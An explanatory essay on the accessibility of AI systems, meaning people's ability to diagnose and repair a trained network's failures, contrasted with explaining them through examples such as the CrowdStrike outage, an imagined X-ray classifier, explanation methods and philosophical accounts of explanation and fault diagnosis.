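# Accessibility of AI systems: diagnosing and correcting an algorithm, and how this differs from explaining it

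## What accessibility means and why trained networks lack it

The accessibility of an AI system is the degree to which given people can find out why it fails and change how it works so that the failure stops. Related concepts such as transparency and explainability concern what people can see and understand of a system, while accessibility also requires that they can act on what they find. This is hard with neural networks, the programs behind current image classifiers and chatbots, because their behaviour is produced by training and not written down in advance. The people who train a network often cannot tell which part of it caused a given mistake.

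The computer scientist David Bau (2024), whose laboratory studies what goes on inside trained models (a field known as interpretability), illustrated the idea with a hotel in *Resilience and Interpretability*, a talk given at the Vienna Alignment Workshop in July 2024. Earlier that month, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had crashed Windows computers around the world, 8.5 million of them by a Microsoft estimate reported in Communications of the ACM. Bau was on a night flight and got stranded in Zurich. The hotel had lost the software that handled its reservations, keys, charges, lights and heating, and guests filled the lobby. By the afternoon the staff were getting people into rooms by opening doors with a master key, keeping track of the rooms on paper and taking payments through a separate card system. But during the night the lights came on every hour and the heating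 went off. When Bau rang the front desk, the staff said they did not understand what the system was doing, could not control the electricity, and were not allowed to cut the power to the whole building because that would be unsafe.

Bau drew three ingredients from this: understanding, control and permission. The staff had all three at check-in, including the authority to decide whether to believe a guest who claimed to have paid already, but they had none for the lights. Bau Lab's *Creating Resilience in AI* applies the list to AI, arguing that people need to know why a system goes wrong and what to fix, and need both the ability and the right to fix it. Bau was interested in resilience, or how well people cope when something happens that nobody foresaw. More testing makes a system perform better on average, and attacking it in advance exposes weaknesses that someone thought to look for.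 Neither helps much with an unforeseen failure, such as lights that keep coming on for no reason anyone can find.

However, the hotel only partly succeeded. The staff used a master key to work around the failed software, but nobody at the front desk repaired it.

### A relation between a system, a failure and some people

Whether a system is accessible depends on who has to correct it and which failure they face. The same hotel staff could deal with their computer system's failure over room keys but not its failure over lighting.

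Accessibility depends on the person and their tools as well as on the failure. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a developer can use a finding about a model to change its design, while an engineer who deploys the model mostly wants to control its behaviour in one application, and a clinician needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant features. Most of the methods in that paper need direct access to the numbers inside a model, which companies often keep private. Even a model that anyone may download can be too expensive to run. Bau's example was Llama 3 405B, then days from release, which takes up 1.6 terabytes and needed about $2 million of hardware. His group was setting up shared machines on which researchers could inspect and alter such a model without holding a copy of it. Those machines would make the model more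 accessible to researchers without changing the model itself.

To correct a failure, someone has to notice it, find its cause, change something, and check the result. The first two steps make up diagnosis. The change is an intervention, which can be either an override or a repair. An override deals with a single case, or lasts for a limited time, and leaves the system itself as it was. A repair is meant to change the system lastingly, so that this kind of failure stops. The last step, verification, means checking that a repair removed the failure and caused no new one.

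Understanding, in Bau's sense, helps people diagnose a problem, control helps them intervene, and they may need permission at any point. Bau's list doesn't include checking, perhaps because a hotel clerk can see at once whether a door has opened. Software engineers include it in maintainability, their name for nearly the same ability as accessibility. The entry *Maintainability* in a guide to the ISO 25000 family of software standards lists parts that include analysability (how well people can diagnose the causes of failures and identify what to modify), modifiability (how well they can change the product without introducing defects) and testability (how well they can set criteria and test whether the product meets them).

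### Debugging an ordinary program

The outage that stranded Bau is also a good example of ordinary debugging. The failure was obvious because the machines crashed. To find the cause, engineers opened a crash dump, a record of a computer's state at the moment of failure. The dump led them to a single instruction in one driver, as CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) recounts. The driver was trying to use the 21st entry of a list that had only 20. The value in that position did not point to valid memory, and trying to read from the address it gave crashed Windows.

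The engineers could then work backwards to the cause. In February 2024 CrowdStrike had released a new type of template for detecting attacks. Its definition declared 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch for five months because the tests, and the first templates that customers received, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program did not need to read the field. On 19 July an update required a specific value in that field.

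Once the engineers knew this, they could easily see what to change. They made the program check the length of the list before reading from it, corrected the number of inputs to 21, and set their build tools to compare the two counts. They also wrote tests that put a specific value into every field. CrowdStrike could then state that the same scenario could not recur. There is good reason to believe this, because the program checks the length before every read, whichever entry an update refers to.

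Conventional software is not accessible to everybody. The fault got past several layers of testing, and a hotel clerk in front of a crashed computer had neither the source code nor the skill to use a debugger. But the fault was in a particular place, where people who had both could read the code, see that it was wrong and correct it.

### What training produces instead

A neural network is a long calculation. An image enters it as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The network consists of many small units in layers, and each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function:

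a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers and the w's are the weights. The b is one more adjustable number, and f is a function fixed in advance (a common choice replaces negative sums with zero). The result, a, is called an activation and goes on to the next layer. The last layer gives the answer, such as the probability that a bone is broken. The weights are the same for every image, but the activations change.

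At the start the weights are random and the answers worthless. The training program feeds in an image for which people have supplied the right answer, measures the error L, and works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. Then it moves every weight a little in the better direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as the weight grows, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over the whole collection of images, usually many times. People choose the layout of the network, the data and the measure of error, but the program sets the weights, and the Llama model in Bau's example has 405 billion of them.

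Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, explained in April 2025 that an ordinary program does what it does because a human programmed it to, but when a generative AI system summarises a document, nobody can say precisely why it chose certain words, or why it made a mistake when it is usually right. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* observes, anyone who has the network on a computer can see all the simulated neurons, the connections between them and which of them activate. The main obstacle is therefore not secrecy but the fact that no line of code corresponds to the fault. The code that runs the network just repeats the multiplication and addition above. It is correct, and the same code runs when the answer is right. A wrong answer comes from the joint effect of a great many weights, most of which also contribute to right answers, and no single weight need look out of place.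 Maintainable software depends on modularity, which means that a change to one component has little effect on the others, but nothing in the training rule favours modularity.

Faults are also harder to notice. A crash is plainly a fault, but machine-learning methods come with an expected rate of error, as the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2023) observe in their quality model for AI systems. One wrong answer therefore does not establish that there is anything to repair, so someone has to see a pattern of errors.

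Anyone who has a network's weights can easily overwrite them or train them further. Bau estimated that the electricity for adjusting a finished model costs about a thousand dollars, compared with a hundred million for producing a large one. But people mostly don't know which change will stop a particular failure without changing the model's other behavior. Bau's laboratory has succeeded in narrow cases, involving single facts and associations. It found where a language model stores the fact that Miles Davis played the trumpet, and could edit the weights so that the model named another instrument. In a few minutes, it also edited an image generator that drew doctors as men so that it produced a more even mix. For general-purpose models as a whole, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al. (2026) concluded in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Computer Weekly, that even developers often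 find it difficult to predict how and why a model comes to behave in certain ways.

### An X-ray classifier that responds to the wrong thing

An imagined case shows the four steps together. A company trains a network to detect wrist fractures in X-rays from two hospitals. One is a trauma centre, where most X-rayed patients have a fracture and the machine prints a small, bright tag in the corner of each image. The other is a clinic with few fractures and no tag. In these images, the tag predicts a fracture almost as well as the bone does, and it is much easier to detect than a hairline crack. Adjustments that strengthen the network's response to the tag lower its error, so training keeps them. The tag is a spurious signal, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task.

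The classifier does very well on new images from the same two hospitals because the tag is there too. Then a third hospital buys it. That hospital's machine prints no tag, and the classifier begins to miss fractures. The software doesn't crash, and although a radiologist may catch a few misses, everyone expects some. The failure comes to light only when somebody compares the three hospitals' error rates.

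The engineer has to choose among several possible causes, such as the tag, a different machine or older patients. She can cover the tag on images from the trauma centre and run them again. Since the bone is unchanged, a drop in the predicted probability of a fracture shows that the tag affects the prediction. She can also paste the tag onto an image of a healthy wrist to see whether the probability rises. Counting how many tagged training images show fractures explains how the network came to respond to the tag. The engineer never finds a faulty line of code, and in this easy case she does not need to know which weights are involved.

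What to change depends on who is changing it. The radiologist can override the classifier for one patient. The company can attempt a repair by cropping the corner off every image before it reaches the network, or by removing the tags from the training images and retraining.

Checking the retrained network is the step that differs most from the CrowdStrike case. There, a short argument covered every possible input, whereas here the company has to rely mainly on tests. It can try the new version on the third hospital's images, and on old images with the tag moved or removed. It should also check whether the classifier still finds the fractures it used to find, since some of its good score may have come from the tag. The new network may also have picked up another trace of the trauma centre, such as the contrast typical of its machine, in which case it would pass every test involving tags and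 the failure would remain.

The radiologist at the third hospital sees the missed fractures but has no training data and cannot retrain the network. The company's engineer has the data and can retrain it, but never sees the patients. They can correct the failure only together, if the hospital reports its misses and the company acts on the reports. If the classifier also missed fractures in small children, for reasons that no test revealed, it would be far less accessible to them with respect to that failure.

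Some researchers hope to automate much of this work. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that attributes a traveller's symptoms after a long flight to a lung infection, when jet lag was more likely. An automated tool reports that internal features related to lung infection were strongly active, while those for air travel and jet lag were inactive. On request, the tool adjusts such features so that the model answers similar questions better. It would be important to check the adjustment, because a model with its lung-infection features turned down might miss a real infection.

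### Other names for the same ability

"Accessibility" has more common meanings than the one used here. It usually refers to use by disabled people, as in *Artificial Intelligence Fairness in the Context of Accessibility Research on Intelligent Systems* (2019), which deals with systems for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. That paper also warns that complex AI makes it harder for these users to investigate failures, which is where the two meanings overlap. ISO/IEC (2023) split accessibility into "inclusivity" and "user assistance" in their general quality model for software. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) uses the word for data and algorithms that are open to inspection, but a system can be open to inspection without anyone knowing how to repair it.

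Most of the literature on finding and fixing faults in AI uses other terms, which overlap only in part. ISO/IEC define intervenability as the degree to which an operator can act in time to prevent harm, though this definition is under revision in a draft second edition now before their members. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses the word only for temporary changes, that is, overrides. Orgad and colleagues use actionability to measure research by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) separates observability, which runs from 0 for a complete black box to 5 for a system whose workings anyone can follow, from correctability, which is high if operators can switch the AI off without disruption or bring in a backup quickly. By these measures the hotel's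 room keys were correctable, although its software remained a black box. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), one of several works on controllable AI, treats explainability as necessary for any human intervention in an AI system's decisions, but whether it is necessary depends on what counts as an explanation.

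## How accessibility differs from explanation

When a network gets something wrong, an engineer can use an explanation method to study its answer. Depending on the method, she may learn which parts of the input mattered, how a different input would have changed the answer, which familiar concepts the network relied on, or which training examples shaped its response. These findings alone don't specify how to change the network.

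### What the explanation methods deliver

Feature attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. LIME, a well-known example, fits a simple linear equation that approximates the network's behaviour in a limited range of cases, and people use the equation to see which features counted most (Fleisher, *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, 2022).

Take the imagined fracture classifier again, which came to rely on a bright tag in the corner of X-rays from a trauma centre. Suppose that one of these images shows both the tag and a real crack. The engineer covers the tag, the crack or both, and notes the probability of a fracture each time:

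| Tag | Crack | Probability of a fracture |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.90 |
| visible | covered | 0.70 |
| covered | visible | 0.40 |
| covered | covered | 0.10 |

Covering the tag lowers the probability by 0.50 if the crack is visible and by 0.60 if it is not, which makes 0.55 on average. Covering the crack lowers it by 0.20 or 0.30, or 0.25 on average. The linear equation that best fits the four results is

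p ≈ 0.125 + 0.55·T + 0.25·C

where T and C are 1 for a visible feature and 0 for a covered one. The equation is off by 0.025 in every row, because the tag matters a little less when the crack is there too and a linear equation can't reflect that. The scores are 0.55 for the tag and 0.25 for the crack, so for this image the network relied on the tag more than twice as much as on the bone. LIME does this with many more regions, covers random combinations of them, and gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. Many tools display such scores as a heatmap, which colours the image by importance.

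A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different output. For example, when a bank's program refuses a loan, the explanation might be that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £3,000 more. Which change is smallest depends on how the designers measure distance between inputs, as Buijsman notes in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023). The designers must decide, for instance, whether £3,000 of income is a larger or smaller change than two years in the same job. Some tools avoid the choice by offering several counterfactuals. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, mentions one called DiCE, which lets users pick the alternative that suits their goals.

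Concepts that people have names for, such as a metal plate in the wrist, are sometimes better for explaining an answer than pixels or account balances. A concept score measures how much an answer depends on such a concept. Researchers collect images with and without metal plates, look for a pattern of activations that separates them, and measure how the output changes as they move the activations along that pattern. Developers can also build concepts into the network. Orgad and colleagues list concept bottleneck models among the methods that give people direct control. Such a network first estimates a set of human-defined concepts and then computes its answer from them, so an expert who spots a wrong estimate can correct it and get a new answer.

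Influence functions estimate, without retraining the network, how an output would have changed if a particular example had counted for more or less in training. Of these methods, this one comes closest to suggesting a repair, because a company can delete or relabel an example. Orgad and colleagues cite two studies. In 2017, Koh and Liang found mislabelled examples this way and made a model more accurate. In 2025, Agia and colleagues identified harmful demonstrations in a robot's training data and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the original set.

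So explanation methods do help people correct systems, but it matters who is using them. Jessica Newman's *Explainability won't save AI*, published by Brookings, describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used such methods. Most used them internally, where engineers ran sanity checks and looked for spurious signals, and the organisations found it difficult to offer explanations to their products' users. Engineers in that position usually have the weights and the training data as well, so it is easy to credit the explanation with a power to correct the system that comes from their other access.

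### What philosophers count as an explanation

Philosophers disagree about what an explanation is, but many accept that it answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" Buijsman borrows an example from Peter Lipton, who asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor. The boy replied that he was full. This may explain why he threw the food rather than eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it rather than leaving it on his plate. Contrasts also matter when a classifier is faulty. Someone could explain why it missed a fracture in one image rather than finding it, or why it generally misses more fractures at one hospital than at two others, without answering the other question.

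According to an account that goes back to Carl Hempel, we explain something by deriving it from a general law and some particular facts. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and somebody has put a magnet near it. Other philosophers think an explanation should describe the mechanism, meaning the parts of a system and what each of them does. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that these two accounts and two others apply to neural networks as they would to anything else in science. They think complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being an explanation. If so, a printout of all 405 billion weights of the Llama model, together with the input and the arithmetic that leads to the output, would seem to explain that output, even though nobody could use it to repair the model.

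On Michael Strevens's account, an explanation would leave out most of that printout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes his view that an explanation should include only what made a difference to the result. An explanation of why a window broke should mention the rock but leave out whatever affected only the pattern of the shards.

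James Woodward's account has the closest connection to action. He holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention, in his sense, is a change to X that affects Y only by way of X and is unrelated to other causes of Y. Barometers fall before storms, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring on a storm, because air pressure is behind both. To explain why Y has the value y, one needs a generalisation G that relates values of X to values of Y, and the fact that X had the value x. These must be at least roughly true, and they must satisfy two conditions:

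G(x) = y, and G(x′) = y′ for some other value x′, where y′ ≠ y

The second condition requires G to give the correct result for at least one intervention that sets X to a different value. The table of four probabilities meets this condition because it shows what the network would have answered if the tag had not been visible.

This is a low bar, and a better explanation covers more cases. It lets people answer many of what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, and it holds over a wide range of interventions. For example, the rule that a spring's force is proportional to how far it is stretched holds only up to a point. Buijsman thinks current tools fall well short of this ideal. A counterfactual tool gives a single alternative case without a generalisation, and a heatmap shows which areas were important but not why.

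### Why an explanation is not enough

The argument that people can have an explanation of a failure and still be unable to correct it has four premises.

1. To explain a failure is to give a true account of what the output depended on.
2. To correct it, people need an action that is open to them, and they need to know that this action would stop failures of that kind and leave the behaviour they want to keep.
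3. The same account of what an output depended on can be true of two systems, although the same action would repair one of them and damage the other.
4. Even people who know which action would work may lack the means or the authority to take it.

The third premise is that people can't always work out from the explanation what an action would do, and the fourth is that knowing what it would do might not help them. An explanation is therefore not enough for accessibility.

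The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Imagine two companies whose fracture classifiers both give exactly the four probabilities in the table. In the first network, the units that respond to the tag respond to nothing else. In the second, they also respond to other small, bright objects, including the screws and plates that surgeons leave in a broken wrist. Both companies set these units permanently to zero. The first classifier then ignores the tag and is otherwise as good as before. The second also ignores the tag, but it can no longer detect metal and begins to misclassify the wrists of patients who have had surgery. The attribution was correct for both networks, but neither company could have used it to tell which network it had.

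A fuller explanation that also covered the units would have warned the second company, but only by including what these units do for other patients' images. It would then explain more than why the network gave this answer to this image.

Something similar can happen even when nobody needs to look inside the system. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) discusses a credit-scoring system that rates a minority group lower than its members' risk warrants. The obvious correction is to raise the group's scores. But if creditworthy members of the minority don't resemble creditworthy members of the majority, the higher scores may mostly go to people who can't repay. More borrowers in the group would then default, and the community would be worse off. Everyone involved might agree on what was wrong with the scores and still choose a correction that does harm.

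*Position* reaches much the same conclusion. It argues that unless researchers specify which actions are feasible and authorised for a given explanation, interventions that rely on the explanation are ill-posed and break the model's behaviour elsewhere. It asks them to define exactly which object an explanation is supposed to change. "Break" is too strong as a general claim, since the first of the two companies intervened without breaking anything else, though it had no way of knowing beforehand that it would succeed.

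Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable. The figure reflects only reviewers' opinions, but it would probably be higher elsewhere, since the workshop was devoted to turning explanations into action. Orgad and colleagues also give the example of a developer who learns that layers 7 and 9 of a network interact. The finding may be true, but it is unclear what the developer should do about it.

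On the fourth premise, Newman recalls that students in England learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam grades partly by their schools' past results, a method that favoured rich schools. They understood the algorithm well enough to be outraged, and protested in cities around the country. She concludes that explainability isn't enough without testing and accountability, and that it is wrong to expect a system's users to force changes to it.

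### Fixes without an explanation

People also stop failures they cannot explain. Suppose an update makes the fracture classifier worse at reading X-rays of older patients. The company restores last month's weights, and the extra misses disappear, although nobody has learned what the update did to the network. AI companies have withdrawn chatbot updates in this way.

Medicine has a long record of such successes, and the philosopher Alex London has used it to defend opaque AI systems in hospitals. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain why it works. This was responsible because they had evidence that patients got better. London also warns against trusting theories too much. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed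 removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. He concludes that hospitals should choose algorithms by their demonstrated performance, whether or not anyone can explain them.

Buijsman objects that a drug is the wrong comparison. Doctors may not know how lithium works, but they can explain why they prescribe it, for example by pointing to trials or to similar patients who recovered. A diagnostic algorithm makes or supports decisions, so the right comparison is with the doctor. This is a good reply if the issue is whether to believe the algorithm's output. For repairing the algorithm, however, London's comparison fits rather well, because the algorithm is then in the position of the patient. Like a doctor who prescribes lithium, an engineer who reinstates old weights can justify the treatment by its results without knowing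 how it works.

Bias is another example. Maya Krishnan argues that companies can largely identify and solve discrimination by examining a system's outcomes and training data, without following the steps it takes to reach a decision. Buijsman accepts this but adds that these checks may miss some problems in practice. Kroll likewise gives much less weight to detailed explanations of a system's mechanism than to careful validation and experiment.

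These cases show that people can correct a failure without an explanation of its mechanism, and without running an explanation method on any single output. But accessibility still involves explanation, because it includes finding out why a system fails, and people who know why can explain the failure at least roughly. The company that reinstated the old weights stopped the failure but lost whatever the update had improved. It doesn't know which part of the update to keep or whether the next one will cause the same problem, so its classifier is accessible only to a limited degree with respect to this failure. If its engineers had traced the misses to a batch of badly labelled images, they could have removed the batch and kept the rest.

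### A true explanation without a fix, and a false one with a fix

Suppose the engineer does discover why the classifier misses fractures in small children. Children's bones have growth plates, strips of cartilage near the ends that look like dark lines on an X-ray. The training data contained few X-rays of children, nearly all of them uninjured, so the network learned to treat any dark line near the end of a small bone as normal. This explanation is true and she understands it, but to repair the classifier she would need thousands of labelled X-rays of injured children, which no hospital is willing to release.

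For this failure, the classifier is barely more accessible to her than before. The explanation is still useful because the hospital can now override the classifier by sending every child's X-ray to a radiologist. If hospitals relax their data-sharing rules next year, she will be able to attempt a repair. The classifier will then be more accessible, although nobody will have learned anything new about why it fails.

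A fix can also work when the explanation behind it is false. Many reformers in Victorian Britain blamed cholera on foul air and wanted sewers to get rid of the smell. Their theory was wrong, but the sewers carried infected waste away from the drinking water. Similarly, an engineer might blame the tag without testing it and crop every image along the edge where the tag appears. The misses could stop because the crop also removed what the network had actually been responding to, a thin, dark border that the trauma centre's machine leaves along the same edge.

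She made the system work, and she can be fairly confident of that if she checks it on enough images. But she is mistaken about why it failed, and this will cause problems when something changes. If the trauma centre buys a machine that prints no tag but leaves a border on the opposite edge, she will wrongly expect no trouble. A successful fix is some evidence for the explanation that led to it, but weak evidence if the fix changed several things at once.

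Critics of methods such as LIME complain that the linear equation is a different calculation from the network's and sometimes gives different answers, so it offers a rationalisation and not a real explanation. Fleisher replies that idealised models in science also misrepresent their subjects, yet scientists learn a great deal from them. Whether an inaccuracy matters for repair depends on where it lies. The error of 0.025 in the equation for the tag and the crack does not matter to a company deciding whether to remove the tag, but leaving out the border would matter very much.

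### Does a good explanation already contain the fix?

Woodward's account supports a serious objection to distinguishing accessibility from explanation. Perhaps accessibility is simply what people have when they can explain a system well. On Woodward's view, explaining an output requires knowing how it would change under some intervention, so knowing how to change things is part of the explanation. An engineer who has an explanation but no idea what to do with it has a poor explanation. The two companies with identical probabilities were in trouble because four numbers give only a limited account of a neural network, and Buijsman's low opinion of current tools supports the same conclusion.

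However, Woodward's interventions need not be anything a person can do, as the encyclopedia entry *Causation and Manipulability* states explicitly. The moon's gravity causes the tides, and physicists can calculate what the tides would be like if its pull were weaker, although nobody can weaken it. There may not even be a physically possible way to do so that meets the definition of an intervention, because anything massive enough to shift the moon would probably affect the tides directly as well. Woodward argues that the causal claim is sound anyway, because people can use a well-supported theory to work out what would happen. Some versions of the account do require that an intervention be possible, but not that it be possible for a particular engineer with a particular budget.

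An ideal intervention is also surgical, meaning that it changes one thing and affects the outcome only through that change. Retraining a network is not surgical, because it may shift every weight. The engineer can know how the classifier would behave if it stopped relying on the tag and everything else stayed the same. But in practice she has to retrain it on altered images, and her explanation does not cover that action.

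Then there is the difference between one output and a standing fault. Write the network as a function

y = f(x, w)

where x is the image, w the weights and y the probability of a fracture. An attribution or a counterfactual shows how y changes with x while w stays as it is. A repair has to change w. The company is looking for new weights w′ such that f(x, w′) is right for the images on which the classifier used to fail, and about the same as f(x, w) for the images it already handled well. In Woodward's terms, explanation methods that work on inputs rely on a generalisation, and a repair replaces that generalisation with another. Knowing how a spring responds to pulling does not amount to knowing how to make a better spring.

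Woodward's definition of an intervention also leaves out some side effects. An intervention on X is defined relative to the effect Y that one wants to explain. It must affect Y only through X, but it can have any other effects that have no bearing on Y. For example, zeroing the units for small, bright objects may be a proper intervention for explaining the classifier's answer on one tagged image, even if it makes the classifier useless for patients with metal plates. Someone repairing the classifier has to take those patients into account.

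Much of the objection still holds, because Woodward's account is not restricted to single outputs. One can also explain the fault itself by asking how the classifier's error rate at the third hospital depends on the share of tagged images in the training data, or on the number of rounds of retraining. If an explanation covers the actions open to the engineer and their effects on the rest of the classifier's behaviour, she already has all the knowledge that accessibility requires, though she might still lack the means or permission to act. On this view, diagnosis is a search for a certain kind of causal explanation.

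The objection also weakens the argument from medicines and old weights. A randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without showing how, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of mechanisms. By Woodward's minimal standard, that is enough for an explanation, and so is the discovery that the misses appear with the new weights and disappear with the old ones. People who fix things "without an explanation" therefore often have one, though not the kind that most researchers in the field are trying to produce. It makes more sense to ask which effects of which actions an explanation covers than to ask whether someone has one.

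### Transparency, opacity, justifiability, contestability and recourse

Fleisher finds three uses of "transparency". It can mean the absence of opacity, or it can describe models simple enough for people to follow without a separate explanation method. Most often it means that a system's code and development are open to the public. Openness of this kind is neither necessary nor sufficient for accessibility. A company that keeps everything secret may still be very good at repairing its own model, which is then accessible only to the company.

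Fleisher draws on earlier work by Jenna Burrell to identify several sources of opacity. Owners keep systems secret, most people lack the training to follow even a simple algorithm, and some models are too complex for their own developers to understand. Publishing a system helps with secrecy, and education helps with the lack of training, but neither helps developers understand a model that is too complex. Even if they come to understand it, they still have to find a change that corrects it.

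The best-known definition of opacity is by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. As Greif quotes it in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, a process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the elements that matter for knowing about it. It is essentially opaque to them if, given their nature, they could not know all of these elements. Like accessibility, opacity is relative to a person and can change over time. But it concerns only what people know, and missing even one relevant element is enough to make a process opaque. The engineer who covered the tag learned one relevant fact about the network but still did not know millions of others, so the network remained opaque to her even though she had learned enough to attempt a repair. The opacity of large networks, even essential opacity,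 therefore does not imply that nobody can correct them.

Humphreys's idea of transparency is closer to accessibility. He describes it as the ability to break a process into modular steps, each acceptable by itself and in combination with the others. This is much the same modularity that makes ordinary software maintainable. If researchers could divide a network into such steps, they would understand it better and could probably repair it more easily.

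Some philosophers prefer justifiable systems to transparent ones. They call a system justifiable if it can help people understand why its decision is correct, whether or not that reflects how the system reached the decision. For example, one program might recommend a treatment based on a statistical proxy, and a second program might then argue for that treatment from medical evidence and the patient's wishes. A doctor may well find this argument more useful than a list of proxies. If the recommendation is wrong, there is no sound argument for it, so a bad argument can alert the doctor to the failure. But to find the cause, someone repairing the first program has to examine what it actually relied on, which the justification may leave out.

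Contestability and recourse mainly concern the people a decision affects. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes contestability as the ability to challenge decisions, and recourse as the ability to correct faulty data and identify clear steps towards a different outcome. Neither requires any change to the system. If an applicant successfully challenges a refusal, that decision is overridden, but the next applicant in the same position is still refused. With recourse, the applicant changes. If a bank's program wrongly marks down people who have moved house recently, the bank can tell them to stay at one address for two years. This advice is clear and feasible, but it doesn't correct the program. Counterfactual explanations are well suited to giving such advice, which is one more reason not to mistake them for a means of repair.

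Contestability can have a wider meaning, however, that overlaps with accessibility. Woodruff and colleagues include cases in which experts in a field work with a predictive algorithm and correct it. Challenges to single decisions can also together reveal a pattern in an algorithm's errors. If a bank records these challenges, its engineers may notice that most of the successful ones come from people who have just moved.

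The 60 participants in the study, who attended five workshops in four countries, also cared about being able to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system, which the study calls negotiability. The hotel staff with their master key had a good deal of this ability.

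## Diagnosis: noticing a failure and finding its cause

To correct a system, people first have to diagnose it. In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers worked out exact definitions of diagnosis for circuits and other machines with known parts. These definitions fit trained networks poorly, and the same reason helps explain why people have had mixed success using explanation methods to find a network's faults.

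### Diagnosis from first principles

An experienced mechanic may know that a certain noise usually means a certain broken part without knowing much about how the engine works. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter (1987) contrasted this kind of diagnosis, which relies on experience of past failures, with one that needs only a description of how the system should behave and observations of what it actually does.

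The description lists the system's components and states what each of them does when it works normally. If the observations contradict the assumption that all components are normal, something is wrong. To find out what, one gives up the assumption for some of the components until the contradiction disappears. Giving it up for all of them would usually work too, but it doesn't help anyone to hear that everything may be broken, so Reiter asked for sets of faulty components with nobody innocent in them. Write SD for the system description, OBS for the observations and AB(c) for the statement that component c is abnormal. A diagnosis is a set Δ of components for which the statements

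SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c not in Δ}

are consistent, provided that no smaller set within Δ would also do. The sign ∪ joins the statements together and ¬ means "not". When nothing is wrong, the only diagnosis is the empty set.

De Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990), in *Characterizing Diagnoses*, give a very small example. An inverter is a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so two inverters in a row should give back whatever went in. An engineer puts in a 0 and gets a 1. There are two diagnoses, because either inverter could be at fault. (Both could be faulty at once, but that set is larger than it needs to be.) She can't decide between them by looking at the output again. She has to measure the wire between the two inverters:

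| Value on the middle wire | First inverter | Second inverter | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | received 0, should have given 1 | received 0, correctly gave 1 | first inverter |
| 1 | received 0, correctly gave 1 | received 1, should have given 0 | second inverter |

One measurement is enough, but only because she knows what each inverter should have done with the value it received.

Knowing how parts fail also helps. Suppose these inverters can fail in only two ways: the output sticks at 0, or a short circuit passes the input straight through. Then they can't both be faulty. A faulty second inverter could give a 1 only by passing on a 1 from the first, and a faulty first inverter that receives a 0 can only give a 0. If the first inverter is the faulty one, the engineer can find out which fault it has by putting in a 1, since a stuck inverter will give 0 and a shorted one will give 1.

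A measurement doesn't always shorten the list of possible diagnoses. Reiter discusses a device with three multipliers, each of which computes 3 × 2. One adder adds the first and second products, and another adds the second and third. Both sums should be 12, but the first comes out as 10. This leaves four diagnoses: the first multiplier, the first adder, the second and third multipliers together, or the second multiplier and second adder together. The first two imply that the second multiplier's product is 6, and the other two imply that it is 4. If an engineer measures it and finds 5, she rules out all four but gets four new diagnoses, each with three faulty parts. If she can assume that only one part is broken, a measurement can only shorten the list or leave it unchanged.

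### Systems that reveal their faults

Some faults stay hidden however long people watch. In 1995 Meera Sampath and colleagues gave the standard definition of a diagnosable system, in which every fault shows itself within a bounded number of steps. They treated a system as something that produces a sequence of events. Operators can observe some of these events, such as commands and sensor readings, but not others, and the faults are among those they can't observe. Let s be any sequence that ends with a fault of type F, and let t be any continuation of it. Faults of type F are diagnosable if there is a number n such that:

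if t has at least n events, every sequence that looks the same to the operators as s followed by t also contains a fault of type F.

Within n events of the fault, the operators can be certain that it has occurred, because no sequence of events without it would have looked the same. The system is diagnosable if such an n exists for every type of fault.

The two inverters show how a system can fail this test. Suppose operators see only the circuit's input and its final output. If either inverter has a short, the circuit always outputs the opposite of its input, so the operators can tell that the circuit is broken, but not which inverter to replace. With a sensor on the middle wire, they would know which one from the next reading.

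If the first inverter sticks at 0, the circuit always outputs 1. As long as only 1s arrive, the output and the middle wire both have the right value, so more sensors wouldn't help. This fault is diagnosable only if a 0 is certain to arrive within some fixed number of steps. CrowdStrike's missing input field went unnoticed for much the same reason, since for five months nothing required the program to read it.

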